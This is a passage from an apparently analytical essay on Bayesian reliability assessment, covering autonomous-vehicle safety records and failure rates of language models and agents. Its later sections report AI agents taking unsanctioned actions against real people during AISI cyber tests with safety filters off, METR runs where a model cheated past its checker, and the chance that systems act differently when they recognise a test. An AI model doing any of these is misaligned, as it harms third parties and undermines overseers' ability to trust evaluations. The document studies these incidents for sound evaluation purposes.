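where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95% confidence. An assessor who starts at 90% already has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double them. At 95% she would need no driving at all. At just under 50% she needs the same distance as in the RAND study.

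So the method doesn't always require more evidence than the classical one. It is conservative about everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it uses her stated confidence as given. Being 90% sure that a new vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong belief, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that anyone could justify it. They are more optimistic about modest requirements. For a farm vehicle with a target of one failure in 10,000 miles and a required rate of one in 1,000, an assessor who is 90% confident that it meets the target needs about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the classical method.

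If she has no opinion about failure rates below the target ε, no amount of failure-free driving will give her any worst-case confidence in a better rate, because the set still includes every prior in which the vehicle exactly meets the target.

### What the driverless record supports

When the RAND researchers published their figure of 275 million miles, it was far beyond any company's test programme. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them since the end of March. At that pace, they would have passed 275 million early in July.

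Waymo's main safety figures count fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and according to Clubic the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes alone. The published totals therefore don't rule out deaths. A count of fatal crashes would also depend on whether it included those that other drivers caused. The table gives the confidence that the fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 human rate, assuming either zero or one fatal event.

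| Method | No fatal events | One fatal event |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, or uniform prior | 94.8% | 79% |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 99.4% | Under 0.01% |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence | 67% | Under 0.01% |

Zhao and colleagues assume that the fatality rate is at least one in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is. This lower limit has no effect on a clean record, but it causes the collapse in confidence after one fatal event. After a fatality, the worst prior puts its 90% at this limit instead of at the target. A vehicle that safe would almost never have had the accident, so the accident is strong evidence that the rate is higher. With 90% prior confidence, the assessor would then need a total of about 1.6 billion miles to be 95% confident again, compared with 435 million under the uniform prior. If the lower limit were one in 10^12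 miles, she would need about 920 million, but she could not learn which limit is right from any amount of driving.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. With 185 events, different default priors give nearly the same estimate of the crash rate, and the remaining doubts are about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human figures because people do not report every minor crash, but the reduction would still be above 70% without it. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions the objection that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may partly reflect automatic emergency braking.

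The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The institute could make this comparison only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage, which other companies are not required to do. It also had to judge which incidents were comparable, and estimated that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles.

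These records strongly support the claim that Waymo's vehicles are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places they serve. The evidence for the claim about fatalities is borderline even if nobody died, and it would take billions of miles of driving to support a claim that the vehicles are 100 times safer.

Test drivers' interventions are more common than crashes, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to fill this gap. Interventions might become rarer because the vehicle has improved, or because its drivers have come to trust it and no longer notice danger in time. Even if the long-term trend is good, the latest software update may have made the vehicle worse.

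### Moving to a new city or a new version

Waymo drove its miles in several cities over several years, but the calculations above assume one unchanging fatality rate. Zhao and colleagues also considered a vehicle that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in city A, enough for an assessor with 90% confidence in the target. The company now wants to operate the vehicle in city B, where the assessor thinks it is probably no less safe.

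| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the number she needs. With a doubt of 20%, she needs more miles in B than she needed in A, where she started with no record, because her 90% confidence in the target applied only to A. Under the worst prior, there is a 20% chance that the vehicle is nearly perfect in A and narrowly fails the limit in B. A very long clean record in A makes this possibility more likely, so beyond some point extra miles in A increase the number she needs in B.

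The same calculation applies to a new software version. The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues think this discards useful evidence. They describe changes that an assessor could be confident are improvements, such as adding an independent safety monitor or moving from deliberately difficult tests to ordinary use. Fixing known faults is another, but some fixes introduce new faults, so the assessor's confidence should reflect how often similar fixes have made things worse.

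### The cost of leaving the prior unfinished

Salako and Muhammad measured how much a partly specified prior can increase the amount of testing required. Their assessor wants at least a 99% probability that some safety software will handle its next 46 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without a failure. With a uniform prior, she first needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure.

They then kept only three facts about that uniform prior:

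- Failure rates up to 1 in a million have a probability of 0.0001%.
- Rates between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 have a probability of 0.0099%.
- Higher rates have the remaining 99.99%.

An assessor who states only these facts needs 46,861 clean demands, about ten times as many. The uniform prior spreads most of its 99.99% over high failure rates, which testing soon rules out. The worst prior puts all 99.99% on one rate, low enough to be consistent with the clean record but high enough to cast doubt on the claim. After 4,602 clean demands, that rate is about 1 in 590, and the worst-case probability of handling the next 46 demands is about 93%. As the assessor states probabilities for more and narrower intervals, her result approaches the one from the uniform prior.

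Failures increase the number of demands needed under both methods.

| Failures so far | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

After nine failures, the default priors would nearly agree, but the conservative figure is still more than five times the figure from the uniform prior, because the worst prior can change with the results. More data alone won't remove the difference, so she also has to justify more of her prior.

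If she states probabilities for only two intervals, a single failure makes the worst-case reliability zero permanently. Suppose she is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and says nothing else. The worst prior puts that 99% on a failure rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out, and the other 1% on rates arbitrarily close to 100%. A million successes would be extremely unlikely at those rates, but they can't raise the worst-case reliability because the prior includes no lower rate that could also explain the failure. The worst-case probability of another success therefore stays at zero.

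Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative. They say it shows what an assessor must accept if her evidence cannot rule out such a prior. Their logic is correct, but a result that no later success can change doesn't help her decide whether to use the software. This is belief inertia again, and adding a belief solves it. If she can also justify a probability that the software is very reliable but not perfect, the worst prior must keep some weight on low failure rates above zero, and tests without failures can change the result again.

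### Caution about one claim can be optimism about another

Which prior in the set is worst depends on the question. Suppose an operator is only 10% confident that the system meets its target failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and has seen 1,000 clean tests. She might want the probability that the failure rate is at most 1 in 200, perhaps because a contract requires it, or the expected failure rate, to decide whether to deploy the system when a failure costs 1,500. The worst prior for each question puts the other 90% of the probability at a different failure rate.

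| Where the prior puts its 90% | Probability of a rate up to 1 in 200 | Expected failure rate | Value of deployment per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 in 200 | 94% | 0.0004 | +0.39 |
| About 1 in 450 | 100% | 0.0012 | −0.80 |

The prior in the upper row is the most cautious one about the contract, but if she used it to decide about deployment, she would deploy, even though the worst expected loss across her set of priors is 0.80 per task. The prior in the lower row is the most cautious about deployment, but under it she would be certain of meeting the contract. A failure rate just above 1 in 200 would break the contract, but the clean tests make it so unlikely that it adds little to the expected failure rate. A rate of 1 in 450 adds more because it fits the tests much better.

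Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in their vehicle example and warn that using the worst-case prior from another question can only make the answer too optimistic. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to support a 99% chance of completing 46 more without failure, a 90% chance of completing 500 or an 82% chance of completing 1,000. Under Salako and Muhammad's three constraints, the number required depends on the claim, and is 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882 respectively. A safety report that calls its result "conservative" should therefore specify which claim it is conservative about.

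### When test results depend on one another

Keeping every justified prior protects the assessor against a badly chosen prior, but not against a wrong model of the tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor is not certain that the tests are independent. Its model adds the probability that a test fails given that the previous one failed. When this is higher than the ordinary failure rate, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. In the extreme case every result repeats the first, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 500 passes a run of tests of any length with probability 499/500.

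Suppose the operator gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10% to a rate of 1 in 500. She might be certain that the tests are independent, or assign 1 of those 10 percentage points to the extreme case of clustering.

| Clean tests | Confidence in the lower rate, tests certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 97.4% |
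| 2,500 | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 20,000 | Almost 100% | 92% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 38% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.4% |

Her confidence rises at first because the tests rule out an ordinary system that fails once in 500 tasks. Later it falls, because even a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks would have only a 0.7% chance of passing 50,000 independent tests. The remaining explanation is that something about the tests stops failures from appearing. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be easier than the system's real tasks, or that the answer checker may be missing failures.

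The researchers found the same rise and fall for three assessors who each expected a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and had a 5% doubt about clustering. They also proved that, under their assumptions, any doubt about clustering, however small, eventually drives the worst-case confidence to zero. Doubt in the other direction, that successes and failures might alternate more often than chance would suggest, had no visible effect when every test succeeded.

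The operator's confidence falls to zero only if she rules out the possibility that her system never fails. If she gave that possibility a 1% probability, it would explain a long clean record as well as clustering does, and her confidence would settle near 50%. Salako and Zhao report better agreement in preliminary work that allows for fault-free software. Either way, a suspiciously long clean record is a good reason to check the tests, for example by giving the grader answers she knows are wrong.

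### Changing road conditions

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises the method for treating every mile alike. A mile driven on a quiet motorway provides little evidence about safety on a crowded street in the rain. A single-rate model does not track the accident rate in each type of condition or the operational profile (the mix of conditions).

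Popov's invented example has five types of driving conditions. The assessor expects about 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles in the worst conditions and 1.3 in the best, and thinks the worst will make up 10% of driving. A fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst conditions. The table shows her confidence that the overall accident rate is below various limits.

| Accidents per 1,000 miles | Before driving | One rate, full prior | One rate, conservative (Popov's figures) | Five conditions |
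|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| At most 2 | 41% | 56% | 54% | 36% |
| At most 3 | 82% | 91% | 93% | 76% |

In the five-condition model, the assessor's confidence falls after 500 miles without an accident. Popov concludes that the conservative method can be optimistic and that assessors should probably avoid single-rate models.

Popov's figure of 93% for the conservative method cannot be right. The full prior belongs to the set, so the worst result in the set can't be higher than the full prior's 91%. Popov seems to have put the whole 82% on a rate of 1 per 1,000 miles, although the prior spread that probability over all rates up to 3 per 1,000. If the worst prior puts it at 3 per 1,000, the worst-case confidence stays at 82%. The same correction reduces the 54% to 41%. Both corrected figures are still above those of the five-condition model, so Popov's main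 point still holds.

Confidence falls because Popov's model treats the test miles as evidence about where the vehicle will drive in future, which is debatable. The fleet spent about a quarter of its miles in the worst condition, so the expected share of such driving rises from 10% to 23%, and the expected accident rate rises from 2.3 to 2.5 per 1,000 miles. If the assessor kept her original forecast of the mix of conditions, the same accident-free miles would lower the expected rate to about 2.0. A company that deliberately tests in bad weather should not conclude that its customers will drive mostly in bad weather. If it tested mainly on easy roads, updating the mix this way would make its vehicles look safer than they are.

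Popov also assumes that the assessor learns nothing about one condition from the vehicle's record in another. The single-rate model assumes the opposite, in effect counting each mile as though the vehicle had driven it in every condition. The truth is probably in between, since a faulty camera could cause accidents both on motorways and in towns. Popov acknowledges that his independence assumption may be hard to justify.

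Crash rates vary by place. In the insurers' study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the sample there was small. An average over these cities would not reliably predict the rate in a new one. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes that the fleet share its accident data for each type of condition, while each vehicle tracks its own mix of conditions. A vehicle that often drives in heavy traffic could then have an estimated accident rate above the fleet average, and the company could restrict that vehicle without recalling the rest. Popov tested this only on invented data, because the public accident databases he examined did not record enough detail about driving conditions.

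## Failure rates of language models and AI agents

A language model's failure rate can differ as much between legal questions, Python scripts and medical summaries as a vehicle's crash rate does between cities. Developers can run thousands of test tasks cheaply, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the published reports on models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o give benchmark results as single numbers. Researchers have proposed reporting the uncertainty as a confidence interval, one posterior distribution, or a range of posteriors from a set of priors.

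### Error bars on a benchmark score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that nobody has seen. The benchmark score is then an estimate of the score on the whole population. If a model fails on a share f of n independent questions, the standard error of the estimate is

√( f(1 − f)/n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of f. For 100 failures in 1,000 questions, it runs from 8.1% to 11.9%.

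This formula works for benchmarks on which models fail often, but not for the operator's clean record. With no failures in 1,000 tests, f is zero, so the standard error and the width of the interval are also zero. With one failure, the interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.3%. The formula relies on a theorem about averages over large samples, and 1,000 tests are too few when failures are this rare. The operator would do better with an exact method, such as the one behind the rule of three.

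Questions are often related, too. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may fail on every question about it. Miller therefore adds a term for each pair of questions on the same passage, which increases the standard error when their scores rise and fall together. In one analysis of Anthropic models, the added terms roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

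Asking the same question again also reduces the variance in a benchmark score less than asking a new one. In Miller's example, a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and repeating each question many times removes at most two thirds of the variance. The rest comes from which questions the benchmark includes.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also keeps to the frequentist approach, although one of its recommendations favours a Bayesian method. It argues that the greater danger is the common practice of reporting no uncertainty. That is fair for most benchmarks, where the methods give similar intervals, but less reassuring for an operator whose tests show no failures.

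### One prior for many related tests

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose a hierarchical Bayesian model for results that come in nested groups, such as questions within subjects within a benchmark. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. In a post about the method, also called *HiBayES*, AISI explains that agent tests involve more complex scenarios and more varied inputs than older question-and-answer benchmarks.

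The model estimates each group's failure rate partly from the results of related groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an AI system fails on about 2% of coding tasks, and the analysis gives that figure the weight of 50 tests in each programming language. A language with no failures in 20 tests then has an expected failure rate of 1/70, or 1.4%. One with no failures in 2,000 tests has an expected rate of 1/2,050, or 0.05%. The 2% and the 50 come mostly from the test results, but they also depend on a prior at the top of the model.

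*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference abstract, compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of whole groups. The hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark for agents. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a simpler Bayesian method, in which testers report a posterior mean with an interval and keep collecting answers until the interval is narrow enough.

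Both methods use a single prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the HiBayES default priors as uniform. Uniform priors do little harm when every group contains dozens of failures. If the records contained no failures, the top-level prior would matter much more, and the operator would again have to choose between default priors.

### A set of priors and an explicit mix of tasks

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues released their method, HIP-LLM, in November 2025 and have since revised it for a journal. Its hierarchy is similar to that of HiBayES, but it uses a set of priors instead of a single prior and includes an explicit operational profile.

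| | Miller | HiBayES | HIP-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | None | One, with default settings | A set, from intervals of settings |
| Mix of tasks in use | Assumed to match the test | Assumed to match the test | Stated as weights |
| Related questions | Larger standard errors | Partial pooling | Partial pooling |
| Result | Confidence interval | One posterior | Range of posteriors |

HIP-LLM gives each type of task its own success rate, with a beta prior. Types in the same domain, such as two kinds of coding, share the mean and strength of that prior, so results on one affect the estimate for the other. The shared mean and strength have their own priors, which are defined by four settings, and the assessor gives an interval for each setting. The software then updates the model for many combinations of values from these intervals, combines the results for the task types according to the operational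 profile, and reports the lowest and highest combined results.

In the main experiments, the expected success rate in a domain could be anything from 8% to 92% before testing, and the average strength of the shared prior ranged from 0.04 to 25 tests. The researchers tried 160 randomly chosen combinations of settings for each domain, so the true range could be somewhat wider than the one they report.

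The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, none of which is a leading model any more. The models failed on 51% to 58% of tasks in two coding benchmarks, 9% to 12% of the yes-or-no reading questions in BoolQ, and 14% to 45% of the multiple-choice reading questions in RACE-H. The researchers had no records of real use, so they weighted each benchmark by its size, which gave reading questions 85% of the total weight. They say these weights are a stand-in and an assessor should estimate the weights from usage logs.

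They also varied the share of RACE-H within the reading questions. The table shows the failure rates that follow from the observed results.

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 52% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

If each task earned 1 unit and each failure cost 4, the break-even failure rate would be 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be worth deploying with any of these mixes, but GPT-4o only with the first. An operator who was unsure of her users' habits could keep a set of operational profiles, just as she keeps a set of priors. This would matter far more for GPT-4o, because whether it is worth deploying depends on the mix.

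The published figures for GPT-4o conflict, so they need caution. The table of accuracies gives it by far the worst score on RACE-H, well below the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but the description of the posterior curves ranks it second best. With the weights in the main experiment, its observed success rate would be about 68%, but the text gives every model an expected success rate of 80% to 87% on the next task. The paper is therefore more useful for its method than for its ranking of the models.

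A set of priors can also be much wider than the assessor intended. In one example, an assessor believes that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks and gives that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. The researchers turn this into intervals of 24 to 90 for one parameter of a beta prior and 3 to 20 for the other. But if the two parameters vary separately, as they can in HIP-LLM, the expected success rate runs from 24/44 to 90/93, or 55% to 97%. She could avoid the extra width by varying the mean and the weight directly.

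HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance of completing several tasks in a row. At a success rate of 81% per task, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 12%. The range of estimates across the set of priors widens as the run gets longer, up to about six tasks, and then narrows. It is narrow for long runs only because the chance of success is close to zero under every prior, so a narrow range doesn't mean the evidence is strong.

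### How much the set of priors changed

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared HIP-LLM with three single-prior methods on simulated data, where they knew the true failure rate was 41.4%. The smaller of two simulations had 1,900 test tasks of four types. The table shows its results with the correct operational profile.

| Method | Median failure rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform priors | 42.2% | 39.4% to 45.1% |
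| Informative priors centred on the true rates | 42.0% | 39.6% to 44.6% |
| HiBayES | 42.5% | 39.9% to 45.4% |
| HIP-LLM | 41.8% to 42.6% | 39.0% to 45.5% |

Using a set of priors made little difference. HIP-LLM's 90% interval was less than one percentage point wider than the interval from uniform priors, and all four intervals contained the true rate. The informative priors did well partly because the researchers centred them on the true rate, as they acknowledge. A fairer test would also include confident but wrong priors, because protection against them is a large part of the case for using a set.

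Some of the HIP-LLM figures for the larger simulation, which has 19,000 tasks, cannot be right, because a median must lie inside its own 90% interval. With the correct profile, the medians range from 42.0% to 42.2%, but the reported 90% interval, which is meant to be the widest in the set, is only 39.8% to 41.7%.

Even if the figures were correct, these simulations would have little relevance to the operator's clean record, because a system that fails on two tasks in five would fail hundreds of times in 1,900 tests. A more useful trial of HIP-LLM would simulate systems that fail once in 500 or 2,000 tasks and count how often each method leads to a bad deployment.

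### Agents that remember

HIP-LLM assumes a fresh session for each task, so it does not cover agents whose tasks depend on one another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say such agents need a different kind of model.

Suppose two agents each handle 100 tasks per session and fail on 1% of tasks overall. The first agent's failures are independent, so it completes about 37% of its sessions without a failure. The second picks up a false belief at the start of one session in 100 and fails every task in that session, but completes the other 99 sessions without a failure. An operator who could not survive 100 failures in a row should prefer the first agent, even though both have the same failure rate.

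Dependence between tests had a similar effect on assessments of ordinary software. One remedy is to count sessions instead of tasks, since separate sessions may still be independent, but this leaves much less evidence. Under the imprecise beta model with s = 2, the upper expected failure rate after 1,000 independent tasks without a failure is 0.2%. If those tasks came from only ten sessions, the upper expected rate of sessions with a failure is 2/12, or 17%.

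In a small experiment with memory, the researchers put 300 BoolQ questions to a model in one continuous session, and the retained text grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then repeated their analysis with an assumed BoolQ success rate of 94.0% or 94.5% instead of 91.5%, to represent the effect of memory, and the results shifted smoothly. This covers the case where memory changes the success rate, but not the case where it makes failures cluster, which is the greater danger for an agent. In future work, they plan to treat a whole interaction as one unit and to model hidden states that change over time and affect the chance of failure.

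### Ten runs out of 122

A set of priors can leave out much of the uncertainty about a failure rate, as a recent incident shows. AISI (2026) reported in August that while it was testing AI agents' cyber skills, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, which involved several models. According to the technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts were unsuccessful and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

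If a run counts as a failure when it includes at least one such action, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 11/124, or 8.9%. The imprecise beta model with s = 2 gives expected rates from 8.1% to 9.7%. Under the uniform prior, the central 95% range for the failure rate itself is about 4.5% to 14.4%, so chance variation among the runs matters more than the choice of prior.

However, the narrow range from 8.1% to 9.7% does not describe any particular model. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI as reporting that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those 2 must have come from one or two runs, so Mythos 5 accounted for eight or nine of the ten failed runs. If it accounted for nine and made 40 of the 122 attempts, its observed failure rate would be 22.5%.

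| Runs | Failures | Expected failure rate, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 10 | 8.1% to 9.7% |
| Mythos 5, 40 runs (hypothetical) | 9 | 21% to 26% |
| Other models, 82 runs (hypothetical) | 1 | 1.2% to 3.6% |

The three ranges do not overlap. An operator choosing a model would need the separate ranges, and the pooled range would mislead her about both.

The test also covered very few situations. AISI's announcement describes one challenge, while its technical paper mentions two. By Miller's reasoning, another thousand runs of the same challenges would narrow the interval, but an operator would still learn very little about how much the rate would vary across others.

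Willison says that AISI also ran the agents with their safety filters off, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model is commercially available in the form that AISI tested. Suppose an operator knows only that the normal safeguards would prevent between none and 99% of such runs. Her expected failure rate on the same challenge would then range from about 0.08% to 9.7%. A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test.

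The counts are also subject to a selection effect, because AISI's security team investigated this evaluation after noticing unusual data transfers. The 122 runs are therefore not a random sample of all its cyber tests. If AISI had run ten evaluations of the same size and only this one had included any unsanctioned actions, the expected rate over all of them would be about 0.9%. The published counts are good evidence that such behaviour is possible and was not a one-off, but weak evidence about how often a deployed agent would do the same.

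### Whether cheating counts as failure

Most people would agree that an unsanctioned attack, as in the AISI case, is a failure, but other cases are less clear. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

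The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model. On a task that would take a person 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail more than half the time by the first estimate and less than half the time by the other two. More runs of the same kind would not make the estimates converge.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they changed the definition of failure on a Python benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 52.9% of tasks when only its first answer counted, and on 50.6% when one correct answer out of three was enough. They require the assessor to supply the definition before using HIP-LLM.

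An operator could put probabilities on METR's three estimates and average them, but this makes sense only if she doesn't know which definition of failure fits her purpose, and she can usually find out. If she needs working software, a run in which the model only got past the checker is a failure, even if it was scored as a success. If the definition depends on a client who has not decided yet, she should calculate the value of deployment under each definition, because only the client can settle the question, however many more tests she runs.

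### System cards, thresholds and safety cases

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the risks that remain. They tend to grade the most serious risks in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has levels called High and Critical for dangerous capabilities. Readers can infer from a grade which safeguards the developer should apply, but not the model's failure rate or how thin the evidence was.

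Some decisions resemble reasoning with a set of priors. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability, although it had not established that it had. This amounts to acting on an upper probability. But "cannot rule out" does not specify that probability, which could be 2% or 60%, so a reader who disagreed with the decision would have no number to dispute.

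Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should estimate the probability and severity of serious harms. They can give these estimates as verbal scores, such as "moderate", numerical ranges or probability distributions. A developer could therefore comply by reporting either a range from a set of priors or only a verbal score.

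Industrial safety standards are more exact. Under IEC 61508, a protection system that acts only on demand must have a probability of failure below 1 in 10 at the lowest safety level and below 1 in 10,000 at the highest. But even a numerical limit can leave room for dispute. Suppose a regulator required a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a developer submitted the operator's 1,000 tests without a failure.

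| Figure that the developer reports | Failure rate | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate, Jeffreys prior | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Expected rate, uniform prior | 0.000998 | Yes, barely |
| Upper expected rate, s = 2 | 0.0020 | No |
| 95% upper bound, rule of three | 0.0030 | No |

The developer could pass or fail on the same evidence, so a limit for an AI system should specify both the number and the quantity that has to be below it.

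A safety case has more room for this kind of detail. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and AI developers have begun to adapt the idea. One step in the argument might be that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The developer could support this claim with conservative Bayesian inference, but would then have to justify each belief about the failure rate separately. In another step, the developer would have to show that the test tasks match the agent's actual work.

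None of these frameworks requires a set of priors. How much a set would add depends on the test record. In AISI's case, it would add a range of less than two percentage points to a figure that has larger problems, and a separate count for each model would be far more useful. After a test record with no failures, a set of priors could show readers that the decision to deploy depended on the prior, which they couldn't tell from a single expected failure rate.

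A regulator that asked for sets of priors would also have to stop developers from choosing them to suit the result. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer that wanted to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 could report the imprecise beta model with s = 1, whose upper expected rate is just below the limit, and leave out s = 2, whose upper expected rate is above it. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the set itself or by making the developer register it before testing, along with the definition of failure and the mix of tasks.
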